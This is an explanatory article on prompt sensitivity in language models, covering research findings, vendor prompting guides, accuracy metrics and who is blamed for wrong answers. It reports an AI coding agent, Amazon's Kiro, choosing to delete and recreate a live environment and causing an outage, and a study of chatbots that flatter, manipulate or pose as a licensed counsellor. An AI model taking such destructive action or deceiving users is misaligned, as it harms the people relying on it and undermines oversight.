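# Prompt sensitivity in AI systems and who answers for unreliable results

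## What prompt sensitivity is and why it raises a question of responsibility

Prompt sensitivity means that a language model's answers change when the wording or format of a request changes but its meaning does not. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A prompt is the text a person gives the model as a request, along with any files or images. Prompt sensitivity matters because people now use these systems for decisions such as whether to see a doctor, and people who get a wrong answer are often told that the prompt was at fault.

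Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to decide, as though they were at home, what care to seek. Three of the four groups had a chatbot to consult. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all well behind today's models. But the case still raises the question of whose failure it would have been if the first participant had been a real patient.

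The episode alone is not enough to establish that. Even very similar messages can differ in meaning, so one may have contained a detail that the other lacked. The chatbot might also have answered the same message differently on a second try.

A cleaner and much more trivial case comes from Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. A small model was told that a man had received a parking ticket and had to pick the likelier cause, either that he had parallel parked on the street or that the meter had expired. Sadrieh phrased the question in seven ways. After "Select the most plausible cause" the model picked the meter, but after "Help me pick the more plausible option" it picked the parallel parking. It answered correctly for four of the seven phrasings, and nobody reading them would guess which four. There is no safe phrasing to learn, either. "Select the most plausible" worked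 on five of the six questions that Sadrieh printed, but failed on the sixth, where "Choose between" worked. Sadrieh chose these questions because they were the most unstable, and the model has only a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the examples illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu and Chu (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, where each position takes in information from the tokens before it. It uses the list at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks one token,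 appends it to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds.

Temperature is the setting that governs how much chance enters the pick. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose the software is choosing between only two tokens, "meter" and "parallel", and "meter" scores higher by one. It picks "meter" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the top token every time. At any setting above zero, the same prompt can produce different answers, which is called sampling variation. Because each token feeds into the choice of the next, one different pick early on can change the rest of the answer.

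A repeated prompt may get a new answer for reasons other than chance. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, names the earlier conversation and the state of the service. The model may also have changed, sometimes without notice. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, compared two versions of GPT-4o and found the later one 48% less likely to produce text that a reader can skim.

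The output also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company offering the product places before the user's text. The model processes both as one sequence of tokens, but the user normally sees only their own part. Yang and colleagues give the example of a travel adviser whose system prompt asks for personal recommendations in a friendly tone, forbids bookings and tells the model to clarify ambiguous preferences. Because this system prompt doesn't mention visas, a user who never saw it and asks for a week in China in July may get a cheerful itinerary with no warning about entry requirements.

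Setting the temperature to zero removes chance but not the effect of wording. A reworded question is a different sequence of tokens, so the model computes different scores. If "meter" narrowly leads after one phrasing and narrowly trails after another, then at temperature zero one user gets the right answer every time and another always gets the wrong one. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models with random sampling switched off and still found many questions that a model answered correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. A user who gets the same answer five times in a row therefore cannot infer from this what another user's phrasing would have produced.

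Why do prompts with one meaning not lead to one set of probabilities? Liu and Chu offer a partial explanation. Let *y* be the correct next token, and let Δ*h* be the difference between the model's internal representations of two such prompts. To a first approximation,

|Δ log *p*(*y*)| ≤ ‖∇ log *p*(*y*)‖ · ‖Δ*h*‖

The gap between the two log probabilities cannot exceed the size of the internal difference multiplied by how strongly the output responds to such differences. In an image classifier that Liu and Chu examined, the representations of pictures in the same class moved closer together through most of the network. In language models, the representations of two prompts with the same meaning started almost together and moved apart, in one three-billion-parameter model from a distance near 0 to about 70. The inequality allows a large gap but doesn't require one, so it proves little on its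 own. Liu and Chu found better evidence when they forced the two representations to coincide at a chosen layer and prompt sensitivity fell. All of their models were small, and it is not yet known whether the account holds for the largest ones.

### What people mean by a bad prompt

The phrase "bad prompt" covers at least three different situations, and only one of them is prompt sensitivity.

A prompt is underspecified when a competent reader could not know what it is asking for. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) created such prompts by deleting necessary details, such as the city from "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" Yang and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any omission of an essential requirement that leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. Their definition covers the missing visa instruction, but the narrower one does not,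 since a competent travel agent would bring up visas unasked. The narrower definition suits questions of blame better because it depends on what a reader needed to know, not on what somebody wished for afterwards.

Even when a prompt truly lacks necessary information, an AI system can respond well by asking for it. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations from their study and found that 16 opened with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot had asked. People without medical training can hardly know in advance which symptoms matter.

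Sometimes the system cannot do the task. A model with no access to live data cannot report today's weather in Pittsburgh, however clearly the user specifies the city and date. The sign of such a limit is that every wording fails, so rewriting the prompt does not help. The useful questions are whether anyone told the user about the limit and whether the system's output disclosed it or contained a made-up answer.

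Sometimes the request is complete and the model can do the task, but the wording happens to lead to a bad answer, as in the parking ticket example. Paraphrasing the request exposes the problem, because the model gives a different answer even though the meaning is exactly the same.

In practice, it can be hard to distinguish prompt sensitivity from a reasonable response to a different request. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that ranked genes from a fixed table of results. Each prompt gave highly stable lists over repeated runs, but for some models two similar prompts produced lists with hardly any overlap. However, one prompt stressed statistical significance and the other stressed effect size. The paper acknowledges that this may have changed the request slightly, and a careful biologist might also have returned two different lists.

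Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that much of the sensitivity in the research literature comes from underspecification, because many studies used prompts with no instruction or no list of permitted answers. On multiple-choice questions, results varied by 20–30% across such minimal prompts and by only 2–3% across prompts with clear instructions. These findings support blaming the prompt, but the case is incomplete. Clear instructions did not remove all the variation, and on some datasets they did worse than the minimal prompts. Pecher and colleagues also acknowledge that other studies find large effects with well-specified prompts.

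Faghih and colleagues were more careful than most to ensure that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. They filtered the paraphrases with two automatic checks, and human annotators then agreed with the result on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. A few flawed pairs will have remained, but too few to explain the findings.

These findings do not show that sensitivity is universal. *Position* (2026), which calls for training models to be self-consistent, describes current models as still highly sensitive to wording. But *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in the one behaviour it measured when it tested four models on 262 checked paraphrases. This is a counterexample, but a limited one, because an overall rate can stay steady while individual answers flip in both directions and cancel out, as Faghih and colleagues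 repeatedly observed.

### Capability and reliability

A model has a capability if it can do a task at least once under favourable conditions. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, without failure, under stated conditions of use. Much of the argument about prompts comes from people answering complaints about reliability with evidence of capability. For example, a user reports a wrong answer, and someone else rewrites the prompt and gets a right one. This shows that the model has the capability, but it also supports the user's complaint, because it shows that the outcome depended on the wording.

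Faghih and colleagues measured how wording affects accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording, 85.7% in at least one wording, and only 58.5% in every wording. So for roughly 27% of the questions, getting a correct answer depended on the wording, and for about 14%, no wording they tried worked. A user who sends one randomly chosen wording can expect a correct answer 73.7% of the time. Of these figures, that one is closest to the reliability a user experiences, and showing that some prompt works does not raise it.

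It is still an average over artificial paraphrases, and real people do not pick their words at random. Zhao therefore argues that reliability is a property of a system and a particular group of users together. Software engineers made a similar point long ago. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults would each surface, on average, once in about 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years would prevent ten times as many. How often a fault does damage depends on how people use the product, and a phrasing that makes a model fail may likewise be rare for one user but ordinary for another.

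### Developer, deployer and user

Three parties influence any answer a model gives. The developer chooses the training data and methods, builds the model, and decides when to release or withdraw a version. It can inspect the model's internals and test the model on as many paraphrases as it is willing to pay for, but it usually doesn't know the particular job that someone has given the model.

The deployer offers the model in a product or service. (Yang and colleagues call deployers "developers", as software companies generally do.) It picks the model, writes the system prompt, connects documents and tools, and sets the temperature where the model's developer allows it. If it keeps logs, it can see the ways many customers phrase the same request and which phrasings lead to bad results. It generally cannot retrain the model, and it may learn of an update only when something breaks. One company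 can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

The user writes the request and sees the answer, but usually does not see the system prompt, the temperature or the exact model version. The user also does not see how the model would have answered other wordings. This matters most, because nobody can tell from a single wrong answer whether the cause was the phrasing, random variation in the model's output or a task beyond the model's ability. The deployer and the developer are much better placed to find out, yet the user is the one told that the prompt was bad.

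Before large language models, engineers typically adapted a model to a task by training it further on labelled examples. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, could take on many tasks from a description or a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. According to Pecher and colleagues, much of the work of specifying the task moved into the design of the prompt. Small changes of wording affected the results, and finding wordings that worked became a skill called prompt engineering. The early practitioners were mostly researchers and programmers who could test dozens of variants against known answers, whereas a patient asking about a sudden headache has one message to send and no known answer to check the reply against.

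Whether it is fair to hold that patient to the standard of a prompt engineer depends on how much wording affects the results after chance and faulty grading are excluded, who can reduce that effect and at what cost, and who should pay for the failures that remain. The law already has tests for the last question, such as whether a maker should have expected ordinary people to use its product as the patient did.

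## How failures come to be treated as the user's prompting problem

Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide to writing requests for the company's Gemini models, acknowledges that different phrasings often produce different responses "even though they all mean the same thing", and advises customers who get a disappointing answer to a prompt to "try rephrasing it". Google gives three ways of asking for a pie recipe as an example, without saying which works best or how anyone could tell. The guide does not blame users for failures, but it gives readers a reason to think, when they later get a wrong answer, that they should have worded the request better.

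### Prompting guides

Most prompting guides are for deployers, who write system prompts and can test them before customers see the results. Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to businesses, publishes a "prompt health checklist" for prompts that don't perform as expected. Some entries describe real faults, such as contradictory instructions or leaving out a company policy the model has never seen. Others describe slips a human reader would barely notice, such as a misspelling of "summarize" or a misplaced comma. The checklist also includes tasks outside the model's capabilities under "Prompt and system design issues", so asking for something the model can't do counts as a prompting mistake. If poor results continue, Google Cloud suggests having another person review the prompt.

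Google Cloud's prompt checklist lists faults in prompts, as would be expected, but it has no entry for a sound prompt that the model handled badly. Google Cloud does also tell customers that there is no right or wrong way to design a prompt and that rigorous testing is crucial.

*Prompting best practices*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, offers a better test. It recommends showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, and says that if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. This comes close to the narrow definition of an underspecified prompt, because it depends on what a competent reader could work out. However, even if the colleague understands the prompt perfectly, Claude may still do something else with it.

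Anthropic says that a user who writes "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" will sometimes get suggestions when they wanted Claude to edit the code, so it recommends "Change this function to improve its performance." That advice is reasonable, since many colleagues would also have replied with suggestions. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes a paragraph that deployers can paste into their system prompts to make the model treat "can you..." as an instruction to do the work. The same sentence may therefore get advice in one product and edited files in another, depending partly on text that the user never sees.

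Some of the supplied text concerns safety. Anthropic tells deployers whose users might ask about medicine doses to add a block of instructions to the system prompt "exactly as written". With the block in place, Claude takes a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine from the product's label and not from memory, because even a small error can harm an infant. Anthropic publishes several versions and tells deployers to use the one for their model. A parent asking a chatbot about a feverish toddler cannot know whether the deployer read that page. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose, the cause may well be the deployer's system prompt rather than the parent's question.

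### Rewriting prompts for each new model

A deployer who has found a prompt that works may have to rewrite it when the model changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells customers to treat the model as "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement" for its predecessors. It advises them to start again from the smallest prompt that does the job, because instructions that helped older models stay on track can add noise or make the answers mechanical. Anthropic has nine separate guides for its current models and advises customers to test any technique measured on one model before using it on another.

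The advice has also changed direction. In 2025 Anthropic told customers that they might need to ask Claude 4 more explicitly for the "above and beyond" behaviour they had got from earlier versions. By 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warned that skills (files of reusable instructions) written for earlier models were often "too prescriptive" and could make the output worse. Anthropic followed this advice itself, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. It removed over 80% of the system prompt of its coding product, Claude Code, for newer models and measured no loss on its coding tests. Google Cloud similarly says that warning a model that something terrible would happen if it made a mistake sometimes improved results with the first generation of models, but now doesn't help and often hurts.

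Even the settings work differently from model to model. In its general guide, Google encourages customers to experiment with temperature and suggests raising it when a safety filter has produced a stock refusal. For Gemini 3, however, Google Cloud strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 because lower values can cause looping or degraded performance. OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't accept a temperature setting while reasoning is switched on.

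A benign reason for much of this is that newer models need less help. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of the company's internal coding tests and cut costs by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these figures "directional" and tells customers to check them on their own tasks. Its coding agent, Codex, can apply the recommended changes to a customer's project automatically, but the customer is still responsible for testing. A deployer who conscientiously added detailed instructions for an older model may now have the kind of prompt that the new guidance treats as the problem.

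### Warnings and workplace training

Developers give ordinary users similar advice in a simpler form. Google's *Prompting best practices* calls writing good prompts "an essential skill" for using assistants like Gemini. In 2024 the company also published a 45-page handbook for business users. According to Android Authority's *Unlock Gemini's full potential*, the handbook recommended stating a persona, a task, some context and a format, and reported that prompts of around 21 words tended to do best. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* tells office workers that making the most of the model "requires a change in how you work with it". An employer who hands out such material also acquires a standard for judging staff, intentionally or not. When a report contains an invented figure, someone can ask whether the employee wrote the prompt as the handbook recommends.

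Warnings also make checking the answer the user's job. An earlier version of Google's *Prompt design strategies* told readers to "Avoid relying on models to generate factual information" and to take care with maths and logic problems. Taken literally, that rules out a large share of what people ask chatbots. Such a general warning is true and better than none, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. It also helps least when users can't easily check the answer, which is often why they asked. Whether it protects a company in court depends on liability law.

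### The "skill issue" reply

In *That's a Skill Issue*, the web designer Jim Nielsen observes that when a model doesn't work as somebody expected, AI proponents often call it a "skill issue", internet slang for a failure that comes from a person's lack of ability. He contrasts this with designers who see a person misusing a product and conclude that its makers lacked skill. When Nielsen kept apologising for misusing a programming tool called Web Origami, its maker wondered whether the tool failed to match what users would expect.

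Nielsen objects that telling users they prompted badly treats the technology as fixed and makes the user do all the adapting, which creates "a priesthood" of people who know the right incantations. This is a critic's short personal post that names no proponents of this reply, so it cannot show how common the reply is, and Nielsen thinks the pattern applies to technology generally. But the post describes the effect on the user well. Nielsen cannot reproduce the results that others report, and ends up thinking that either the claims are false or the fault is Nielsen's own.

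The reply is also very hard to refute, because no user can try every possible prompt to prove that a better one didn't exist. Often one did, as tests by Faghih and colleagues showed, and a patient enough critic could have "fixed" the prompt.

### Amazon's "user error"

A dispute at Amazon shows the same kind of attribution, though wording played no known part in the failure. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make some changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours.

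Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It said the event was very limited and affected only a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. But according to the Financial Times, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and the engineers didn't need the usual approval from a second person. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected its cloud business.

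So the argument was about access permissions, and neither side's account depends on how the engineer phrased the request. But the form of the explanation carries over to prompts. The outage required both a person giving a tool too much access and the tool then selecting a destructive course of action. Calling it "user error, not AI" excludes the second cause. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. This is right about the permissions, because a tighter role would have stopped Kiro, a faulty script or a tired engineer, but it doesn't explain why Kiro selected deletion.

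Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This seems compatible with the claim of user error, although The Decoder doubts it. A company can guard against its users' mistakes without admitting that its tool was at fault, and Amazon says it wanted to learn from the event. But the new rule does show that calling something user error doesn't settle who is best able to prevent it. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

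### Whom users blame

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence on whether users accept this kind of attribution. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, they studied manipulative chatbot replies by interviewing 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29, each for about an hour or more. Every participant looked at 11 scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply to the same user message. Participants who saw a reply as manipulative said who was responsible for the manipulation.

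In one scenario the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor. Of the 34 participants, 22 held the company responsible, 8 the model and only 2 the user. When the chatbot supported an answer with dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. More participants blamed the user in a scenario about excessive flattery. Six did so, one of them because users "just blindly trust" the model. Disclaimers complicated the question for one participant, who held both the model and the company responsible but felt that a disclaimer put the company "in a grey area".

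None of this concerned failed prompts. The user's message was identical in both halves of each scenario, so participants had no bad wording to compare with a good one. The sample was also small and young. Still, participants seem to have blamed the company less when the problem looked like a malfunction than when it looked like a decision. An answer that changes with the phrasing looks like a malfunction, so companies may well escape some of the blame for it, though that is a guess. Some participants responded to the manipulation by planning to prompt better, for instance by asking for just the facts with no promotion or flattery. They had taken on the job of correcting behaviour they themselves called manipulative. Others thought a user could do little.

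### The best case for blaming the prompt, and what it assumes

In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, a member of the company's technical staff, makes a good argument for prompting as a skill. A prompt never settles everything about a job, so the model has to guess what the user wants on the points left open, and a longer job involves more guesses. Shihipar finds that with Fable 5, the user's ability to clarify these points now limits quality, so if a long task "comes back wrong", the user probably needs to spend more time defining them or planning for them.

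To get better at it, Shihipar also suggests that users ask Claude to look for their blind spots, interview them one question at a time, or mock up four very different designs so that they have something concrete to react to. Shihipar edited the model's launch video this way. Claude first made a few colour-graded versions to choose from, but Shihipar didn't know what good colour grading looked like and so asked Claude to teach the basics instead.

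Pecher and colleagues found that clear instructions removed most of the variation they saw with minimal prompts. Google gives the example of a user who asks why a router's light is blinking yellow and gets generic advice until they paste in the troubleshooting guide for that model. Some requests really are unclear, and no developer can know about an office's house style or a customer's router unless somebody provides the information. People who learn to use such a flexible tool can be expected to get better results.

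But a user can be blamed for a failure only if they could have known the better prompt beforehand. They often could have when the prompt lacked a fact. The owner of the router could have looked up the manual, although they may not have realised that the model needed it. Users are much less likely to know which of several phrasings with the same meaning will work, as in the parking ticket question. Google's advice to rephrase and try again helps users find a better prompt only after a failure, and only if they recognise the failure. A cook can usually spot a bad pie recipe, but a patient with a sudden headache may not know that the advice they received is bad.

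Developers also learn what works by testing. OpenAI told customers that GPT-5 had "no single deterministic best configuration" and that they should experiment systematically. That advice covered settings for reasoning and length, but OpenAI also relied on test runs for its finding about leaner prompts. If the company that built the model has to test prompts to learn which ones do well, it can hardly expect customers to know in advance.

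Shihipar concedes that some unknowns will surface however carefully the user plans. The field guide answers that users who can't know the right prompt can still know to ask the model what is missing. This is probably the strongest version of the case, but it suits a software project that lasts for days better than a single question from a worried person. A model can also ask for missing information without being invited to. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask when the answer could materially change the result. But OpenAI also gives deployers prompt text that tells the model to complete the work it is already authorised to do before it asks clarifying questions. If a product has that text in its system prompt, its users may get a guess instead of a question, and they won't see the instruction that caused it.

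## Measuring how much answers change with wording

Anyone with access to a system can test whether wording affects its answers by asking each question in several wordings and counting how often the answers change. The counting is easy, but it is hard to make sure that the wordings all ask for the same thing. If they don't, the different answers may all be correct.

### Choosing the questions and rewording them

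The questions should have checkable answers, and the model should be able to get some of them right. A model that fails a question in every wording looks perfectly stable on it. Faghih and colleagues found this with a version of Qwen 2.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 0.4% correctly and declined to answer 97%, and paraphrasing rarely changed the outcome. Sadrieh therefore also measures stability on only the questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording.

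The tester then has to decide which part of the request to reword. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded only the instruction, such as "Write a word that does not contain the letter". In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) objected that real users rarely separate an instruction from the material it applies to, so they reworded whole requests. Rewording only the instruction suits a deployer who will use one fixed instruction for thousands of customers, while rewording the whole request is better for judging what happened to one person.

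Most researchers now use a language model to write the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to reorder clauses, swap in safe synonyms or change the tone, for example to formal, casual or inquisitive. They threw out any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since near copies would make a model look more consistent than it is. Paraphrases can also stray into sentences nobody would type, so Cao and colleagues had people revise each one until it read naturally.

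Even natural paraphrases are tidier than the messages people send. Faghih and colleagues therefore argue that their results are a lower bound on the instability real users would see. That is plausible, but messy messages also leave out information, which may justify a different answer.

### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

Paraphrases can easily drift in meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives some examples. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" usually mean the same thing, but someone who dislikes chihuahuas may love dogs. "Club" can replace "nightclub" unless the speaker meant a sports club. Dropping "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice while keeping nearly every word, so counting shared words can't detect drift.

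Faghih and colleagues used two automatic checks. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the two questions were interchangeable, and used a separate program to test whether each implied the other. The implication must hold in both directions, so a swap from "chihuahua" to "dog" should fail because, although every chihuahua is a dog, not every dog is a chihuahua.

Without such checks, some drifted paraphrases get through. Mizrahi and colleagues checked about 5,000 automatic paraphrases by hand and found that 10% were invalid on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and about 16% on another. Removing the invalid ones barely changed how the models ranked, so the researchers concluded that hand-checking was unnecessary. This is reasonable for an average over some 200 wordings, where one bad paraphrase has little effect, but not for a test that requires a correct answer in every wording,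 where a single drifted paraphrase can make a model fail the whole question. If 5% of paraphrases have drifted and each question has eight of them, about a third of the questions will contain at least one that has drifted (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%).

Faghih and colleagues tested how much this mattered on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, by requiring GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase as well. The filter's agreement with human annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. GPT-3.5 remained just as unstable. Its usual grade across wordings differed from the grade of its original answer on about 13% of questions under either filter. That figure fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Faghih and colleagues' conclusion that their findings don't depend on the filter holds for the weaker models. For the stronger ones, the stricter filter removed a third to a half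 of an already small effect, some of which probably came from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning. This is less of a concern for their TruthfulQA results, where annotators already agreed with 98% of the original filter's decisions.

### Fixing the settings and grading the answers

Everything except the wording should stay constant, including the model version, the system prompt and any worked examples. Testers usually set the temperature to zero so that random variation isn't mistaken for an effect of wording. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) calls the output at that setting only "quasi-deterministic", so a careful tester also repeats identical prompts.

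The grader has to apply the same standard to every wording, or a change in the form of an answer may look like a change in its correctness. Faghih and colleagues treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number. For factual questions, they used four models as judges and accepted a grade only when at least three agreed, including both OpenAI judges. One of those two was GPT-4.1-mini, which had also written and checked the paraphrases and was one of the models being tested. The other judges reduce the risk that its tendencies affected the result, but an independent model would have been a better choice.

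The judges could also mark a factual question as "not attempted". A model that answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another has changed its behaviour, perhaps for the better, but it was not correct either time.

### Computing the results

Suppose a test has *N* questions in *k* wordings each. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in wording *j*, and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy is the share of all these answers that are correct:

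average accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*k*) Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

Best-case accuracy counts a question if at least one wording gets a correct answer. Strict accuracy counts it only if every wording does:

best-case accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

strict accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

The flip rate is about the answers that were correct in the original wording. Let *o*ᵢ be the grade for the original wording of question *i*, and *m*ᵢ the most common grade across all its wordings:

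flip rate = (questions with *o*ᵢ = 1 and *m*ᵢ = 0) / (questions with *o*ᵢ = 1)

A reverse flip rate does the same for answers that started out wrong and became right. Finally, the spread compares whole wordings. If *A*ⱼ is the model's accuracy when every question appears in wording *j*, then

spread = maxⱼ *A*ⱼ − minⱼ *A*ⱼ

Here is an invented model that answers six questions in three wordings each.

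| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Four of the six questions got conflicting answers across wordings, but the bottom row doesn't show this, because average accuracy is 50% and the spread is zero. Best-case accuracy is 83% (five of six) and strict accuracy is 17% (one of six). The original wording got questions 1, 2 and 4 right, and the majority answer to question 2 is wrong, so the flip rate is one in three. The average didn't move because the original wording got question 3 wrong and the majority answer to it is right.

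Sadrieh shows that the spread cannot exceed the gap between best-case and strict accuracy. The two are equal only if one wording is best for every question and one is worst for every question. In the table the gap is 67 points and the spread is zero, so all of the variation comes from which wording is paired with which question. In Sadrieh's tests of four real models, that pairing accounted for an average of 54% of the variation on individual questions. A prompting guide could teach users a wording that worked best for every question, but it could not do the same when a wording helps with some questions and hurts with others.

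Best-case and strict accuracy both depend on how many wordings the tester tries. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each wording of a question correctly, independently of the others, it will get all of them right 59% of the time with five wordings but only 35% of the time with ten. Extra wordings also raise best-case accuracy, absurdly so on multiple-choice questions, where a model that guesses at random among four options, separately for each of ten wordings, will be right at least once 94% of the time. Faghih and colleagues reply that lucky guesses are rare when the model has to write its own answer. That is true of a question such as the capital of France, but less so of one with only two plausible answers.

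A deployer often has plenty of customer requests and no answer key. For tasks in which a model sorts texts into *C* categories, Errica and colleagues offer a measure that needs no correct answers. If *p*꜀ is the share of rewordings that lead the model to choose category *c*, then

sensitivity = −Σ꜀ *p*꜀ ln *p*꜀ / ln *C*

The score is 0 when the model always picks the same category and 1 when it picks all categories equally often. With two categories and 30 rewordings, a 15–15 split gives 1 and a 27–3 split gives 0.47. A low score doesn't mean the answers are right. Llama 3 scored 0.127 when it sorted questions by type and 0.043 when it sorted scientific papers by field, but it classified about 85% of the questions and 63% of the papers correctly.

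### Steady averages, unsteady answers

The July 2026 study by Faghih and colleagues applies these measures most fully. It tested 13 older models on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. Four of the models were from OpenAI, two were versions of Llama and seven were versions of Qwen. The newest commercial model was GPT-4.1, so the figures don't describe the frontier models of late 2026.

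Average accuracy on the paraphrases was mostly within five points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. But the original answer's grade differed from the majority grade on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades. Both maximums come from the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on maths problems. For GPT-4.1, the original answer's grade differed from the majority on 3% to 14% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and 8% to 30% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades.

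Changes also cancel out in practice, as they did in the invented table. A Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both in the original wording and by majority vote. The published rates imply that 65 of its 385 original answers were correct, and that paraphrasing lost 22 of these and gained 22 others. Another 45 questions moved between a wrong answer and no answer. The headline figure for this model, 23%, counts all of these changes in grade, but only about half of them affected whether the model was right.

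GPT-4.1 was much steadier. On TruthfulQA, majority voting changed 5.8% of its originally correct answers to wrong ones and 13.5% of the rest to correct ones. But it correctly answered 45% of the questions it had originally missed in at least one other wording.

Some of the published numbers conflict. Strict accuracy for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K is 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 answers at least one paraphrase correctly, but not all of them, in at least 27% of paraphrase sets. Each of those sets must contain conflicting grades, so the share of conflicting sets should be at least 27%, but the main table lists 21%. Perhaps that table left out the original wording. The best-case, average and strict figures for TruthfulQA are the same wherever they appear, so they are safer to rely on.

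On GSM8K, all 13 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points on average, possibly because they had seen the original problems in training and partly remembered them. Faghih and colleagues point out that memory can't explain everything, because models also succeed on some paraphrases after failing on the original. Some paraphrases may also have drifted from the original meaning, since GSM8K was the benchmark on which annotators agreed least with the automatic checks.

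Larger models were generally more consistent, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. On TruthfulQA, the largest Qwen 3 model had a best-case accuracy of 75.5% and a strict accuracy of 44.1% without reasoning. With reasoning, the figures were 87.6% and 69.8%, so the gap shrank from 31 points to 18, which is still large. The comparison is a little rough because the two results cover different numbers of questions, 388 and 275, but it suggests that today's models, which are larger and usually reason, should do better than those in the study.

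Faghih and colleagues also tested a remedy they call self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes several paraphrases of the question and then answers with all of them in view. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-4o was the exception, falling from 20.9% to 18.4%.

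For several models, a rise in wrong answers outweighed the gain. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% correct to 12.3%, but its wrong answers went from 39.5% to 68.2% because it stopped declining questions it couldn't answer. A user who can't check the answers would probably have been better off before. The published results also don't show whether answers agreed more often across wordings, which is what a remedy for prompt sensitivity should achieve.

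### Earlier studies and what has changed

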